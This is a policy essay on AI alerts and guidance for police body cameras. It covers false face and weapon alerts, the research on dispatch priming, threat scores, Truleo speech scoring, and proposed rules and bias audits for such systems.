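Police may object that a 40-second delay and a string of qualifications make a match useless to an officer already standing next to a violent man. The delay is the more serious problem, since saying "possible resemblance, unconfirmed" takes about two seconds. Leaving those words out would not make the match any more reliable.

A review could finish too late for an officer who is already talking to the person. The control room can reduce this risk by sending a second officer nearby as soon as the alert arrives, without waiting for the review. If the match is wrong, the result is a wasted journey, provided that the second officer knows the match is unconfirmed and keeps a distance. The first officer can continue the conversation without hearing a name that is probably wrong.

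An immediate alert takes the officer's eyes off the person for a moment and may make an innocent person's movements look threatening. In the patrol example, false alerts outnumber correct ones by about two to one, and only some of the correct alerts would concern violent people. The benefit of speed would have to be large to outweigh the harm from false alerts.

A force can compare immediate alerts with alerts that a person has reviewed first, using staged encounters, some with the wanted person and some with a look-alike. It should record injuries, drawn weapons and wrongful detentions. If reviewed alerts regularly arrive too late to help, the force could hire more reviewers or limit the watchlist to fewer people. If neither is enough, it should drop the alert, because without review the officer would have to judge the match with the least help and the least time.

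## Threat scores and weapon alerts

An officer can check a possible name by asking a question, but may not have time to ask anything when alerted to a possible gun. A warning about a weapon also changes how the officer interprets what the person does next. The best evidence for this comes from experiments with messages from police dispatchers, because no comparable experiment with AI alerts appears to be public.

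### What officers did after a dispatcher's warning

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, put 306 serving American officers through a firearms simulator and published the results in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019). The officers came from 18 agencies and had served for an average of 11 years, according to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

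In Taylor's experiment, each officer stood alone with a laser pistol in front of a blank screen and heard the same call about a possible trespass. An unfamiliar white man was walking around a house and peering in at the windows. A control group of 100 officers heard nothing more. The others heard a randomly assigned update while supposedly driving to the scene. Half were told that the man "appears to be holding a gun" and half that he "appears to be talking on a cell phone".

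The screen then showed a man who fitted the description, facing the officer with a hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out either a phone, as if to film the officer, or a handgun, as if to fire. About half the officers saw each version.

| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man with the phone | Officers who shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 100% |
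| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 50 officers, so the true gap between the gun message and no message could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 52 percentage points. Even 16 points would be a serious effect. Taylor designed the scene to look like an attack, so the percentages don't show how often police shoot people holding phones.

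All the officers who saw the man draw a gun fired, so there were no failures to fire that the gun message could have prevented. The message might still have made officers fire sooner. Taylor observed informally that officers expecting a phone fired much later than the others when they saw a gun. If this is right, false reassurance can endanger an officer, just as a false warning can endanger a bystander.

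Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what you already believe. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from his university, he rejects the idea that officers always put their own safety first. Officers who were correctly told about the phone were much less likely to shoot.

The officers seemed unaware of the effect. Taylor told the Inlander newspaper that they often said they decided because the hand came out of the pocket, and that none mentioned the dispatcher. A force that uses weapon alerts should therefore log every warning an officer receives, because interviews after a shooting may not reveal that a warning played a part.

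### Expecting a gun and seeing one

A warning could make an officer readier to shoot before the person appears, or it could make an ambiguous object look more like a gun. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, tried to separate these effects with a drift diffusion model. The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that ends when the total reaches one of two boundaries:

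total after t seconds = αβ + δt + noise

The person shoots if the total reaches α and holds fire if it reaches 0. A larger α means more caution, because the person needs more evidence for either choice. The start point, β, represents prior expectation, and a value above 0.5 means the person already leans towards shooting. The drift rate, δ, represents how the person reads the evidence, with positive values pushing towards "shoot". The model also includes the time the person takes to see the picture and press a button. Researchers can estimate expectation and reading of evidence separately by fitting the model to response times as well as choices.

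Participants saw photographs of Black and White men holding either a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In one version of the task, a message before each picture correctly stated the man's race. Half of these messages also described him as armed, and 75 percent of those descriptions were accurate. In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 100 officers to this version or to one without messages.

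A false weapon message led the officers to "shoot" more people holding harmless objects. Their error rate on unarmed men was 21.7 percent, compared with 13.3 percent when the message gave only race. A true weapon message helped them recognise guns, lowering their error rate on armed men from 25.0 to 14.5 percent.

In the model, these changes come from the drift rate. After a weapon message, evidence from a gun pushed more strongly towards "shoot", and evidence from a harmless object pushed less strongly away from it. The start point moved slightly away from "shoot", which surprised the researchers. To check that measure, they gave students in a separate study more points for shooting, and the start point moved towards "shoot", as expected. If the model is right, telling officers to keep an open mind may not be enough, because the warning also affects how they interpret the object once they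 see it.

#### Race and the decision to shoot

When no messages came before the pictures, race affected how students read the object, and they shot 23.1 percent of unarmed Black men and 18.3 percent of unarmed White men. Officers started slightly closer to "shoot" for Black men, but race had no significant effect on their errors. Johnson and colleagues think this initial bias was less likely to affect the outcome because officers were more cautious than students.

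In the model, neither group showed racial bias when the messages gave race in advance. This is weak support for having a device announce a person's race, because the messages were never wrong and the task began after someone had decided whom to confront. There were also too few results from officers to rule out a small difference in errors.

#### Silence as a message

The students' results also show how the absence of a warning can mislead people. Without messages, students failed to shoot 24.0 percent of armed men. When they were used to weapon warnings and a message gave only the man's race, they failed to shoot 32.9 percent of armed men. In that version of the task, a message without a weapon warning usually meant that the man was unarmed, and the students seem to have relied on this even when he was holding a gun. An officer used to weapon alerts could make the same mistake when the detector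 misses a gun.

### From a dispatcher's voice to an AI alert

In Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, Taylor says he expects the effect with any early information about a weapon, "regardless of the source". His experiment tested only a dispatcher's voice, but the inference is reasonable. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels influenced volunteers equally whether they came from a computer or a person. An AI alert can also give an officer the same information as the dispatcher's message at the same point, before the person is in view.

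Other parts of the comparison are uncertain. Taylor's messages arrived before the encounter, while an alert from a body camera could arrive during one. The alert could also include a picture, which might help an officer spot a mistake or might make the warning more persuasive. Each officer in his experiment heard only one call, so none had a chance to learn that the warnings were unreliable. After dozens of false alerts, officers might stop reacting to alerts. They would then shoot fewer people by mistake, but would also ignore the true warnings that justified buying the system.

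Cautious wording may not solve the problem. In Taylor's study, the dispatcher said only that the man "appears to be" holding a gun, and 62 percent of officers still shot him when he was holding a phone. Taylor did not test a blunter message, so the cautious phrase may have helped a little. It is also unknown whether a later correction would undo the effect of a false warning.

### When a name carries a warning

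An identification becomes a threat cue when the record attached to it describes the person as dangerous. In *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), the Edmonton Police Service said it was testing whether body cameras could alert officers to people with "safety flags and cautions from previous interactions", such as "armed and dangerous". Officers in the trial did not see the matches, so no false match could influence them on the street.

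If officers did receive such alerts, a false match would attach someone else's danger label to a stranger. If every face on Edmonton's two lists were equally likely to be falsely matched, about nine in ten false matches would carry a caution, because the list of people with cautions is much longer than the list of people with serious warrants. In the patrol example, a list of about 7,000 faces produced 0.66 false alerts per shift across 50 officers, so there would be about three false cautions every five shifts.

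Suppose one of them appears while an officer is talking to a man about a noise complaint. The officer is in much the same position as Taylor's officers who had heard about a gun, except that nobody has reported one. Asking for identification is the obvious way to expose the error, but the man would then reach into his jacket for a wallet, which the officer could mistake for an attack.

Edmonton police say they would eventually use the alerts only when officers were responding to a call or had begun an investigation, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Officers would then scan fewer strangers and therefore get fewer false matches. But a larger share of the remaining errors would occur when officers already expected trouble.

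A force should require that "the system shall not show a caution until a document, a fingerprint or a reviewer using details other than the face has confirmed who the person is." A tester can check this by attaching a fictitious caution to one sibling's photograph and having the other sibling walk past the camera. Even after confirmation, the officer should receive the fact behind the caution and its date, because "armed and dangerous" could refer to something that happened last week or to an arrest ten years ago.

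### Threat scores in Fresno

About ten years ago, police in Fresno, California, tried Beware, software that rated people and addresses. ABC30 reported that its maker, Intrado, bought commercial personal data and combined it with arrest records to produce a numerical score and a green, yellow or red rating. The software could also search the internet and social media for information about a person.

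A council member asked the police for his own rating. ABA Journal's *This high-tech police department trawls social media, license plates* reports that he was green but his home was yellow, possibly because of a previous resident. He objected that officers would treat anyone who stepped out of his front door as "the yellow guy". Beware could transfer a warning from one person to another because both had lived at the same address, much as a false face match does because two people look alike.

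The American Civil Liberties Union objected to Intrado's plan to keep its method secret (ACLU). Secrecy also makes a score less useful to police, because an officer who sees a yellow score cannot tell whether it reflects a recent violent crime, which might justify waiting for backup, or an angry post by a former tenant.

Fresno police stopped using the colours after public criticism, Valley Public Radio reported in *Fresno PD Drops Color-Coded Threat Assessments* (2016). A council vote later ended the city's use of Beware, according to Government Technology.

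### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

Weapon detection software looks for an object, which gives people something specific to check. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, three people checked an alert and correctly cancelled it, but police still came.

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert, software that searches images from the school system's cameras for guns, flagged him. By 7:06, the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a school safety facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled the alert. This timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

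The software had also sent the alert to other staff for their information. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

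At 7:17, at least 11 minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Allen says officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Afterwards they looked at the alert image, and several concluded it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. If they had seen the image on the way, they might have approached him differently.

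The school superintendent said that the program had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. That is true of the detector and the three reviewers, but the warning that reached patrol officers described a person with a weapon instead of a possible gun in an image, and it left out the reviewers' conclusion.

The Baltimore Banner reported that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the original error on the lighting and other problems with the image. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. If the inspector general is right, a phone held at the hip could trigger the same mistake.

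The report found that fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023 had required a call to police, so people who receive unreviewed alerts see many that need no action from them. Some of these alerts may still have been reasonable detections, such as a toy gun, that needed no police response. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them from the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing the number of recipients, showing everyone the alert in the same app and training staff twice a year.

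A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School, where they found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

### How often a weapon alert would be right

Suppose a hypothetical body-camera detector catches 95 percent of guns and gives a false alert in 1 percent of encounters without one. If a gun is present in 1 in 1,000 encounters, there would be 100 guns in 100,000 encounters. The detector would catch 95 of them and give false alerts in 999 of the other 99,900 encounters. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9 percent, would be correct.

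The result depends heavily on how common guns are in the encounters where officers use the detector:

| Encounters with a gun | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

A police force could improve the precision of its weapon detector by switching it on only for calls about weapons. But officers on those calls already expect a gun, so a correct alert would tell them less. A false alert would seem to confirm the caller's report, even if the caller and the software had both mistaken the same phone for a gun.

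Buyers should also ask whether the 1 percent false-alert rate applies to each image or to each encounter. A ten-minute encounter contains 600 images if the software checks one per second. If each image had a separate 1 percent chance of a false alert, nearly every encounter would produce at least one. Limiting false alerts to 1 percent of encounters would then require an error rate of about one in 60,000 images. Real errors tend to cluster, because the same phone can trigger false alerts in many successive images, so the force needs to measure the rate per encounter by testing the software on whole encounters.

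The 95 percent figure also needs checking, because an ordinary camera cannot show a gun under a coat. If only one gun in five is visible, a detector that detects 95 percent of visible guns finds 19 percent of all guns. When it gives no alert, the chance that the person has a gun falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200.

### Requirements for warnings

A warning should describe what the camera recorded: "A weapon alert shall name the object, its position and the time it was in view, and shall not describe the person as armed or dangerous." The officer might hear "Possible handgun, right hand, seen for one second". The officer then knows where to look, and the alert makes no claim about the person's intentions. A false alert worded this way can still cause harm, since the message in Taylor's experiment also described an object.

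At Kenwood, officers received a report of an armed person that no longer reflected the reviewers' conclusion. To prevent this, "every warning shall state its source, its age and whether a person has confirmed it, and shall keep these details when anyone forwards it." A tester can check this by sending a practice alert through the control room and writing down what the patrol officer hears. A warning from police records should give the age of the event, because a recent database update can make an old incident look new.

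The officer also needs to know what the camera missed. The requirement could read: "If either of the person's hands was out of view, the alert shall say so." This adds a few words when time is short, so the force should use fixed phrases such as "left hand not seen" and practise them with officers.

A correction needs to be at least as prominent as the original warning: "A cancellation shall reach everyone who received the warning, with the same sound, and shall cover the original image until each recipient acknowledges it." If officers are already on their way, a dispatcher should tell them directly and have them repeat the correction back. Hundreds of cancellations could become a distraction, so the better remedy is to send alerts only to reviewers at first, which would have kept the Kenwood alert from reaching the principal.

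Finally, the rule against green boxes should apply to weapons: "The system shall never indicate that a person is unarmed." Officers may still be reassured when there is no alert, as the students appear to have been. Training should therefore include scenarios in which the detector misses a person's gun.

### The harm of withholding a true warning

Police may object that an officer could die if a reviewer is slow or wrongly cancels an alert. Taylor himself considers it unrealistic to expect dispatchers to hold back reports of weapons, or officers to ignore them. Johnson and colleagues also found that true warnings can help officers recognise a gun.

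Whether warnings help overall depends on how often they are right. In that experiment, a true weapon message prevented 10.5 errors per 100 armed men, while a false one added 8.4 errors per 100 unarmed men. If both kinds of error were equally serious, the messages would have to be right at least 44 percent of the time to do more good than harm. A force should not adopt that number as a standard, because the officers in the experiment were pressing buttons and expected the messages to be mostly right. But it illustrates how a warning that helps when it is right 75 percent of the time could do harm when it is right only 9 percent of the time.

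A weak warning can justify a cautious action. If taking cover from a real gun does 20 times as much good as needlessly standing behind a car does harm, an alert needs only about a 5 percent chance of being right to justify taking cover. Drawing a weapon needs much stronger evidence. But an alert that prompts an officer to take cover also makes the officer expect a gun. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time to look before they decide, which seems sensible, but his experiment did not test them.

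Review would make the alerts much more reliable. If reviewers passed on 95 percent of true alerts and 5 percent of false ones, the 1,094 alerts in the example would shrink to about 90 true and 50 false, so about 64 percent would be correct. Review would also block five warnings about real guns and delay all the others. When officers are still driving to a call, much of that delay can pass before they arrive, so a force should review every alert before passing it on.

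Once an officer is face to face with someone, even a one-minute review could be too slow. An immediate alert would help most when the officer is looking elsewhere, for example at a second person. A force should allow immediate alerts only for an object in plain view, and only after repeating Taylor's experiment with its own officers and the actual alert. Some officers should receive no alert, some an immediate alert, and some an alert followed by a cancellation. Half the scenes should contain a phone and half a gun. The force should record mistaken shots, how long officers take to fire, and whether they move to cover. If the immediate alert increases mistaken shots without making officers faster or safer when there is a gun, the force should leave it off.

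## Guidance during an encounter and the evidence from body-camera analysis

A weapon alert can make force more likely, but guidance could in principle calm an encounter before anyone uses force. No public trial appears to have tested such guidance during real encounters. The best evidence comes from recordings of how officers speak and from a large Chicago trial of training that officers took before going on patrol.

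### What recordings of traffic stops show

*Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) analysed 981 traffic stops that police in Oakland, California, made in April 2014. The researchers asked 70 people to rate 414 of the officers' remarks. The raters did not know the driver's race, but they scored remarks to Black drivers about a quarter of a point lower for respect on a four-point scale. The researchers then built a statistical model that scored features such as apologies, thanks and reassurance, and applied it to all 36,738 remarks in the recordings.

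Officers' remarks to white drivers scored higher for respect than their remarks to Black drivers, even after the researchers controlled for the officer's race, the driver's age and sex, and the outcome of the stop. The average difference was small, at 0.05 on a standardised scale, but the disparity was larger at the extremes. White drivers were 57 percent more likely to hear a remark from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61 percent more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. The gap was already present in the first 5 percent of a stop, before most drivers had said much.

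The model's scores matched the average rater's about as well as the raters' scores matched one another, but they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings of single remarks. Errors of that size matter little in an average over thousands of remarks, but a live system would have to score each remark individually, right after it was spoken.

The same research group then studied how stops escalate in *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct* (Rho, Harrington and colleagues, 2023). They examined 577 stops of Black drivers in one American city, 81 of which ended in a search, handcuffing or arrest, and counted what officers did in their first 45 words, which took about 27 seconds. Officers opened with an order in 22 percent of the escalated stops and 8 percent of the others. They gave no reason for the stop in 38 percent of the escalated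 stops and 15 percent of the others. In a model that also controlled for local crime rates and the driver's sex, each extra order raised the odds of escalation by 29 percent, and giving a reason roughly halved them.

Rho and colleagues also played these openings, with the driver's voice masked, to 188 Black American men. When a clip contained an order and no reason, listeners said 81 percent of the time that they would worry about the officer using force, compared with 47 percent when it contained a reason and no order. The clips differed in other ways, such as the officer's tone, so the missing reason may not account for the whole gap.

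### Why a pattern may make poor advice

The best software that Rho and colleagues trained on the first 45 words correctly distinguished stops that escalated from those that did not 71 percent of the time. Half the stops in their test set had escalated, compared with only 14 percent of all 577 stops. If the software were equally accurate on both kinds, it would flag about 57 of the 81 stops that escalated and about 145 of the 496 that did not, so only 28 percent of its warnings would be correct.

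A simple rule, such as raising an alarm whenever an officer opens a stop with an order, does no better. It would have flagged George Floyd's encounter with police in 2020, in which all nine things an officer said to him in the first 27 seconds were orders, according to Rho and colleagues. But in their data, about seven in ten of the stops that opened with an order ended without a search, handcuffs or an arrest.

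The warning would also come late. Software that needs the officer's first 45 words cannot improve them, and can only suggest a repair.

Changing an officer's opening words may not change the outcome of a stop. An officer who already suspects a driver of carrying drugs may both open with orders and search the car because of that suspicion. The officer would then search the car even after a politer opening. Rho and colleagues found no driver who refused to follow an order or answer a question in the openings of the escalated stops, and their results held when they controlled for the legal reason the officer recorded. Drivers' defiance is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but no record shows what the officers privately suspected. The researchers also excluded the only two stops in which officers used force, so their findings concern searches, handcuffing and arrests.

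*Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training* (Camp, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether advice works. Oakland officers took a four-hour course. One part recommended five habits, including giving the reason for the stop early and reassuring the driver. The researchers compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's course with 302 from the four weeks after. Officers used an average of about 3 of the habits per stop before the course and 3.4 after it. Officers became more likely to reassure drivers and to express concern for their safety, but no more likely to greet them, which they already did in over 80 percent of stops.

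The mix of warnings, citations and arrests did not differ significantly between the two periods. Camp and colleagues reported this to show that the two sets of stops were comparable, but a larger study might have found a difference. The change in language is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when they compared each officer only with himself or herself. For now, the sound reason for advising officers to explain a stop is that the driver deserves an explanation and may be less frightened after hearing one.

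### Software that scores officers' speech

Truleo, an American company, sells software that rates officers' language in body-camera recordings so that supervisors can praise or correct it. This feedback comes after the encounter, but a live adviser might learn to reward the same language that the software rates highly.

Ian Adams of the University of South Carolina led randomised trials of Truleo at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. WBHM's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* calls the study independent, though a buyer should still ask who paid for it. In Aurora, which was under court-supervised reform, unprofessional language became less common. In Richland County, highly professional behaviour rose by 82 percent over six months, according to *Report unprofessionalism declined when Colo PD used AI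 to review bodycams* (2024). The results summary described in that article did not report any change in unprofessional behaviour there. Truleo's chief executive called the summary "absolutely conclusive proof" that reviewing all footage improves professionalism. But the two agencies improved on different measures, so neither result confirms the other.

Officers can also learn to tailor what they say to the software's scoring rules. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reported that the software awards points for professionalism when an officer uses more than 25 words to explain something, and that some officers told the researchers they were deliberately playing to the rules. Adams wondered whether this matters if officers behave better. It matters when officers can raise the score without serving its purpose. For example, "Your left brake light is out"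 is a complete explanation in six words, and adding another twenty would earn the points without helping the driver.

Truleo's own evidence is weaker. Its *Paterson Police Department reports a 50% increase in camera activations* compares one department's 2023 figures with those for 2022, so anything else that changed there between the two years could explain the increase. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of the claimed benefits. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, has funded a randomised trial by Arizona State University researchers in three Arizona agencies. The trial measures officers' activity, such as stops and tickets, as well as Truleo's own scores. This is a better design because officers can raise a score without changing anything else. The results do not appear to be public yet.

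### What AI-drafted reports get wrong

Several companies sell software that turns body-camera audio into a first draft of a police report. An AI system that advised officers during an encounter would have to interpret the same kind of audio, but no officer would correct its mistakes before they affected the encounter.

The University of South Carolina team ran a randomised trial of report-writing software in 2024. According to R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), the software did not make officers more efficient, because checking its output took up the time they saved on drafting. In a follow-up study released in May 2026, AI-assisted reports scored lower for accuracy and for usefulness to investigators. The researchers concluded that the reports read like "a good college essay but a bad police report". Fradella and White's *AI is writing police reports*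 (2026) adds that errors can get through even when officers review the drafts.

Speech unrelated to the encounter can cause errors. In Heber City, Utah, a draft report described an officer turning into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), which retells a local television report, points out that a mistake this absurd is easy to catch. A draft that said a man reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it would look plausible. A live adviser that made the same error could suggest that the officer was about to face a gun.

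AI transcription software also often attributes words in body-camera audio to the wrong person, according to Northeastern University research described in Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026). If an officer says "I'll break the window" and the software assigns the words to the driver, the system will base its advice on a threat the driver never made. The Oakland studies largely avoided this problem by paying professional transcribers, so their results probably overstate what a live system could do.

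### The Chicago training trial

*A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that police can reduce force by changing how officers think. The study randomly assigned 1,059 of 2,070 Chicago officers to a course called Situational Decision-making, while the rest took other police training.

The course lasted 16 hours, split into four sessions, usually several weeks apart. Officers learned to notice their own stress and to recognise "thinking traps", such as assuming the worst or taking a stranger's behaviour as a personal insult. In an exercise called the "camera view", they described only what a camera would have recorded, leaving out interpretations such as disrespect. They also practised about 12 scenes in a simulator and then had to explain to trainers what else might have been happening in them.

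| Outcome in the four months after training | Untrained officers | Trained officers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force, per 1,000 officers a month | 38 | 29 |
| Discretionary arrests, per 1,000 officers a month | 37 | 28 |
| Days off for injury, per officer a month | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Use of force and discretionary arrests each fell by 23 percent. The discretionary arrests were for charges such as disorderly conduct and disobeying an officer, which often depend on how an officer reacts to being annoyed. Trained officers were otherwise about as active as their colleagues, so the declines did not come from avoiding work.

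The data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly half in the use of force to no change. There were too few shootings to test for an effect on lethal force, and the researchers had not named injuries as an outcome in advance. The benefits also appeared to fade, with force 12 percent lower and discretionary arrests 18 percent lower over a full year. The funders included the Motorola Solutions Foundation, the charitable arm of a company that makes body cameras.

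#### What could become a prompt

An earpiece could give officers some of the course's prompts during an encounter, such as "What else could I be missing?", a question they learned to ask themselves. It could also remind them to separate what happened from what it seemed to mean, or to think of a second way to respond. Because the effects of training fade, such reminders might help preserve them.

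But the trial tested training before duty, and most of the course cannot be conveyed in a one-sentence prompt. Officers argued with colleagues who had interpreted the same video differently, and tried out the ideas on patrol between sessions. The prompt "What else could explain it?" may bring back a practised habit for officers who have done this, but others may find it vague and badly timed. A department should treat prompts as a possible supplement to training, and expect no effect from them until a trial finds one.

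Talking to officers after an encounter is safer than guiding them during it. Dube and colleagues describe an earlier study in which supervisors asked officers to reflect on recent decisions, and the officers then became less likely to make arrests. Software could help by finding suitable recordings, and a supervisor would have time to notice if it had transcribed the words incorrectly.

### A rule for guidance

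A reasonable starting point is to widen the ban on advising force: "Guidance may suggest time, distance, more information or another explanation, but shall not urge force or faster action." The rule favors caution because rushing at someone needlessly can start a fight, while an unnecessary wait for a second officer usually wastes a few minutes.

The rule works well for a man standing alone in a car park with a knife, where "Keep the car between you" could give everyone more time. Other cases expose gaps:

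- A driver has stopped breathing. The rule would block "Start chest compressions now", so it needs an exception for first aid.
- A man is holding a dark object. "It may be a phone" offers another explanation, but in the dispatch experiments officers who expected a phone seemed to react later to a gun. Guidance can ask the officer to look again, but must not suggest that an object is harmless.
- A woman is being beaten. "Step back and wait for backup" suggests both distance and time, and would be terrible advice.

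It would be better to limit guidance to natural pauses: "The system shall give guidance only before the officer gets out of the car, during a records check, or while the officer waits for backup with nobody at immediate risk." The third case is the most difficult. Software that mixes up speakers cannot reliably tell when somebody is in immediate danger, so the officer or a dispatcher would have to confirm that nobody is. Under this limit, the system could not help rescue a conversation that is going wrong, which is the use a manufacturer would most like to demonstrate but also the one with the weakest evidence.

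A requirement should also control the wording of the prompts: "The system shall use only prompts from a list that the department has approved." A reviewer can read a list of 30 prompts in a few minutes, but a language model that composes its own advice could produce a sentence that nobody has tested. However, fixed prompts will sometimes be too general to help.

Testers can check whether the system follows the rule by playing it recordings of fights, medical emergencies and quiet conversations, some with a television on or several people talking at once. Any breach, including a prompt outside a permitted pause, should count as a failure. Testers should also put officers through simulated encounters with and without the prompts, because permitted words can still have a bad effect.

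#### Would hesitation endanger officers?

An officer who stops to consider other explanations could be too slow to respond to an attack. The Chicago results are reassuring on this point. In one test, trained officers decided what was happening in a photograph slightly faster than officers who had not taken the course. In the simulator, they were more likely to shoot people who posed a direct, deadly threat, without shooting more of those who did not. Dube and colleagues say the course taught officers to make the most of the time they had rather than to slow down.

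None of this shows that spoken guidance is safe during an attack. An officer who has learned to consider alternatives does so without outside help, but has to hear and understand a prompt before using it. That extra step is a good reason not to give guidance during an attack, but it matters much less while the officer is still in the car.

#### Distraction and blame

Overlays can block an officer's view, and a spoken prompt makes it harder to hear the other person. Restricting guidance to pauses reduces these problems, but an officer who makes ten stops in a shift would hear the same reminder ten times and might soon stop listening. A department can check recordings after a month to see whether officers still follow the reminder.

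Officers may also blame the system for a bad decision. If a supervisor punishes an officer for ignoring bad advice, other officers will follow the next bad prompt to protect themselves. A workable rule is that guidance never counts as grounds for a stop, a search or force, and that departing from it is not by itself misconduct. The system should log each prompt with the audio that preceded it, so that investigators can see whether the officer, the manufacturer or the department was at fault.

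R Street Institute reports that the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, refuses AI-assisted police reports because they make it hard to distinguish the software's contribution from the officer's testimony. AI guidance during an encounter could create a similar problem, so an officer who writes "I feared he was reaching for a weapon" should have to disclose any AI prompt that suggested it.

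#### Translation is guidance too

In August 2026, Winnipeg police added a translator for more than 50 languages to a body-camera pilot involving 40 officers, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *AI translator coming to Winnipeg police body cams* (2026). Translation needs some of the rules above, even if a department regards it as a convenience, because errors can change how people act. If a man says "I don't have a knife" and a passing bus drowns out the "don't", the officer hears a translated threat and may act on it, just as if the system had warned the officer to prepare for an attack. The translator could also turn an officer's polite request to search a bag into an order, and the man might open the bag because he thinks he has no choice.

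Banning machine translation would leave some people unable to explain themselves at all. A better rule separates routine questions from phrases where a mistranslation could be dangerous: "If a phrase concerns a weapon, a threat, consent or a legal right, the device shall mark the translation as unconfirmed and offer a human interpreter." To test the device, bilingual actors can read a few hundred such phrases aloud beside a busy road while testers count how many translations reverse the meaning. Waiting for an interpreter may prolong a stop. In an emergency, the officer can ask the person to repeat the phrase and should keep watching the person's hands.

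### One stop and three prompts

Suppose an officer pulls over a car at night because a brake light is out. The driver is alone and has the radio on.

Before an officer opens the door at a traffic stop, the system should use the earpiece to remind them to start with the reason for the stop. This prompt requires no prediction about the driver and comes early enough to affect the officer's first words. Little is lost if it turns out to be useless.

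The officer forgets it and begins with "Turn the engine off. Hands on the wheel." The driver obeys, but his hands are shaking and he doesn't look up. The officer takes his licence back to the patrol car, wondering what the driver is hiding. During the records check, the officer hears through the earpiece, "What else could explain what you saw?" The system may give this prompt too, at first only in a trial with officers who have had similar training. The officer has time to think, and fear is an obvious explanation, since most of the men who heard such openings in the study by Rho and colleagues said they would worry about force. The prompt doesn't rule out that the driver is hiding something.

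As the officer walks back, a song on the car radio includes a line about a gun. The software attributes the line to the driver, combines it with the two opening orders and predicts escalation. Its third prompt would be "Threat detected. Get him out of the car now." The system should withhold this prompt because it urges faster action outside a permitted pause. It also relies on a lyric mistaken for the driver's speech and on a kind of prediction that would probably be wrong about seven times in ten. Unless the officer sees a weapon, he can explain the broken light and hand back the licence.

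## Testing for bias at every step

A perception aid can treat one group worse than another even if every officer using it is fair. The software may confuse some faces more often than others, and the watchlist may leave out some people who meet the same criteria as those on it. Officers may also carry cameras mainly through certain neighbourhoods, or react differently to the same alert. An audit has to measure each of these separately, because a good result at one step does not rule out bias at another.

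| Where groups can fare differently | What to measure for each group |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's errors | FPIR and TPIR at the threshold and watchlist size in use |
| The watchlist | Share of the people who meet the written criteria whom the force has actually listed |
| Where officers and cameras go | Faces scanned per 1,000 residents in a year |
| How officers respond | Share of alerts with similar scores that lead to a stop, a search, handcuffs or force |

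The groups should include combinations such as Black women, because an average for all women or all Black people can hide a large difference.

### The software behind the Police National Database

British investigators can search the Police National Database with a picture of an unknown suspect. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 such searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs, using software from Cognitec.

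The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of facial recognition software with 401 volunteers. The testers searched for the volunteers' faces among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04 percent for white volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers. It was 3.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men.

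The middle column of the table below shows the expected number of false results per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. The right-hand column shows how many searches per 1,000 would miss people who are in the database, at a stricter threshold of 0.9.

| Group | False results at 0.8 | Missed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All white | 0.4 | 87 |
| White women | 1 | 79 |
| White men | 0 | 95 |
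| All Asian | 40 | 21 |
| Asian women | 30 | 31 |
| Asian men | 53 | 10 |
| All Black | 55 | 131 |
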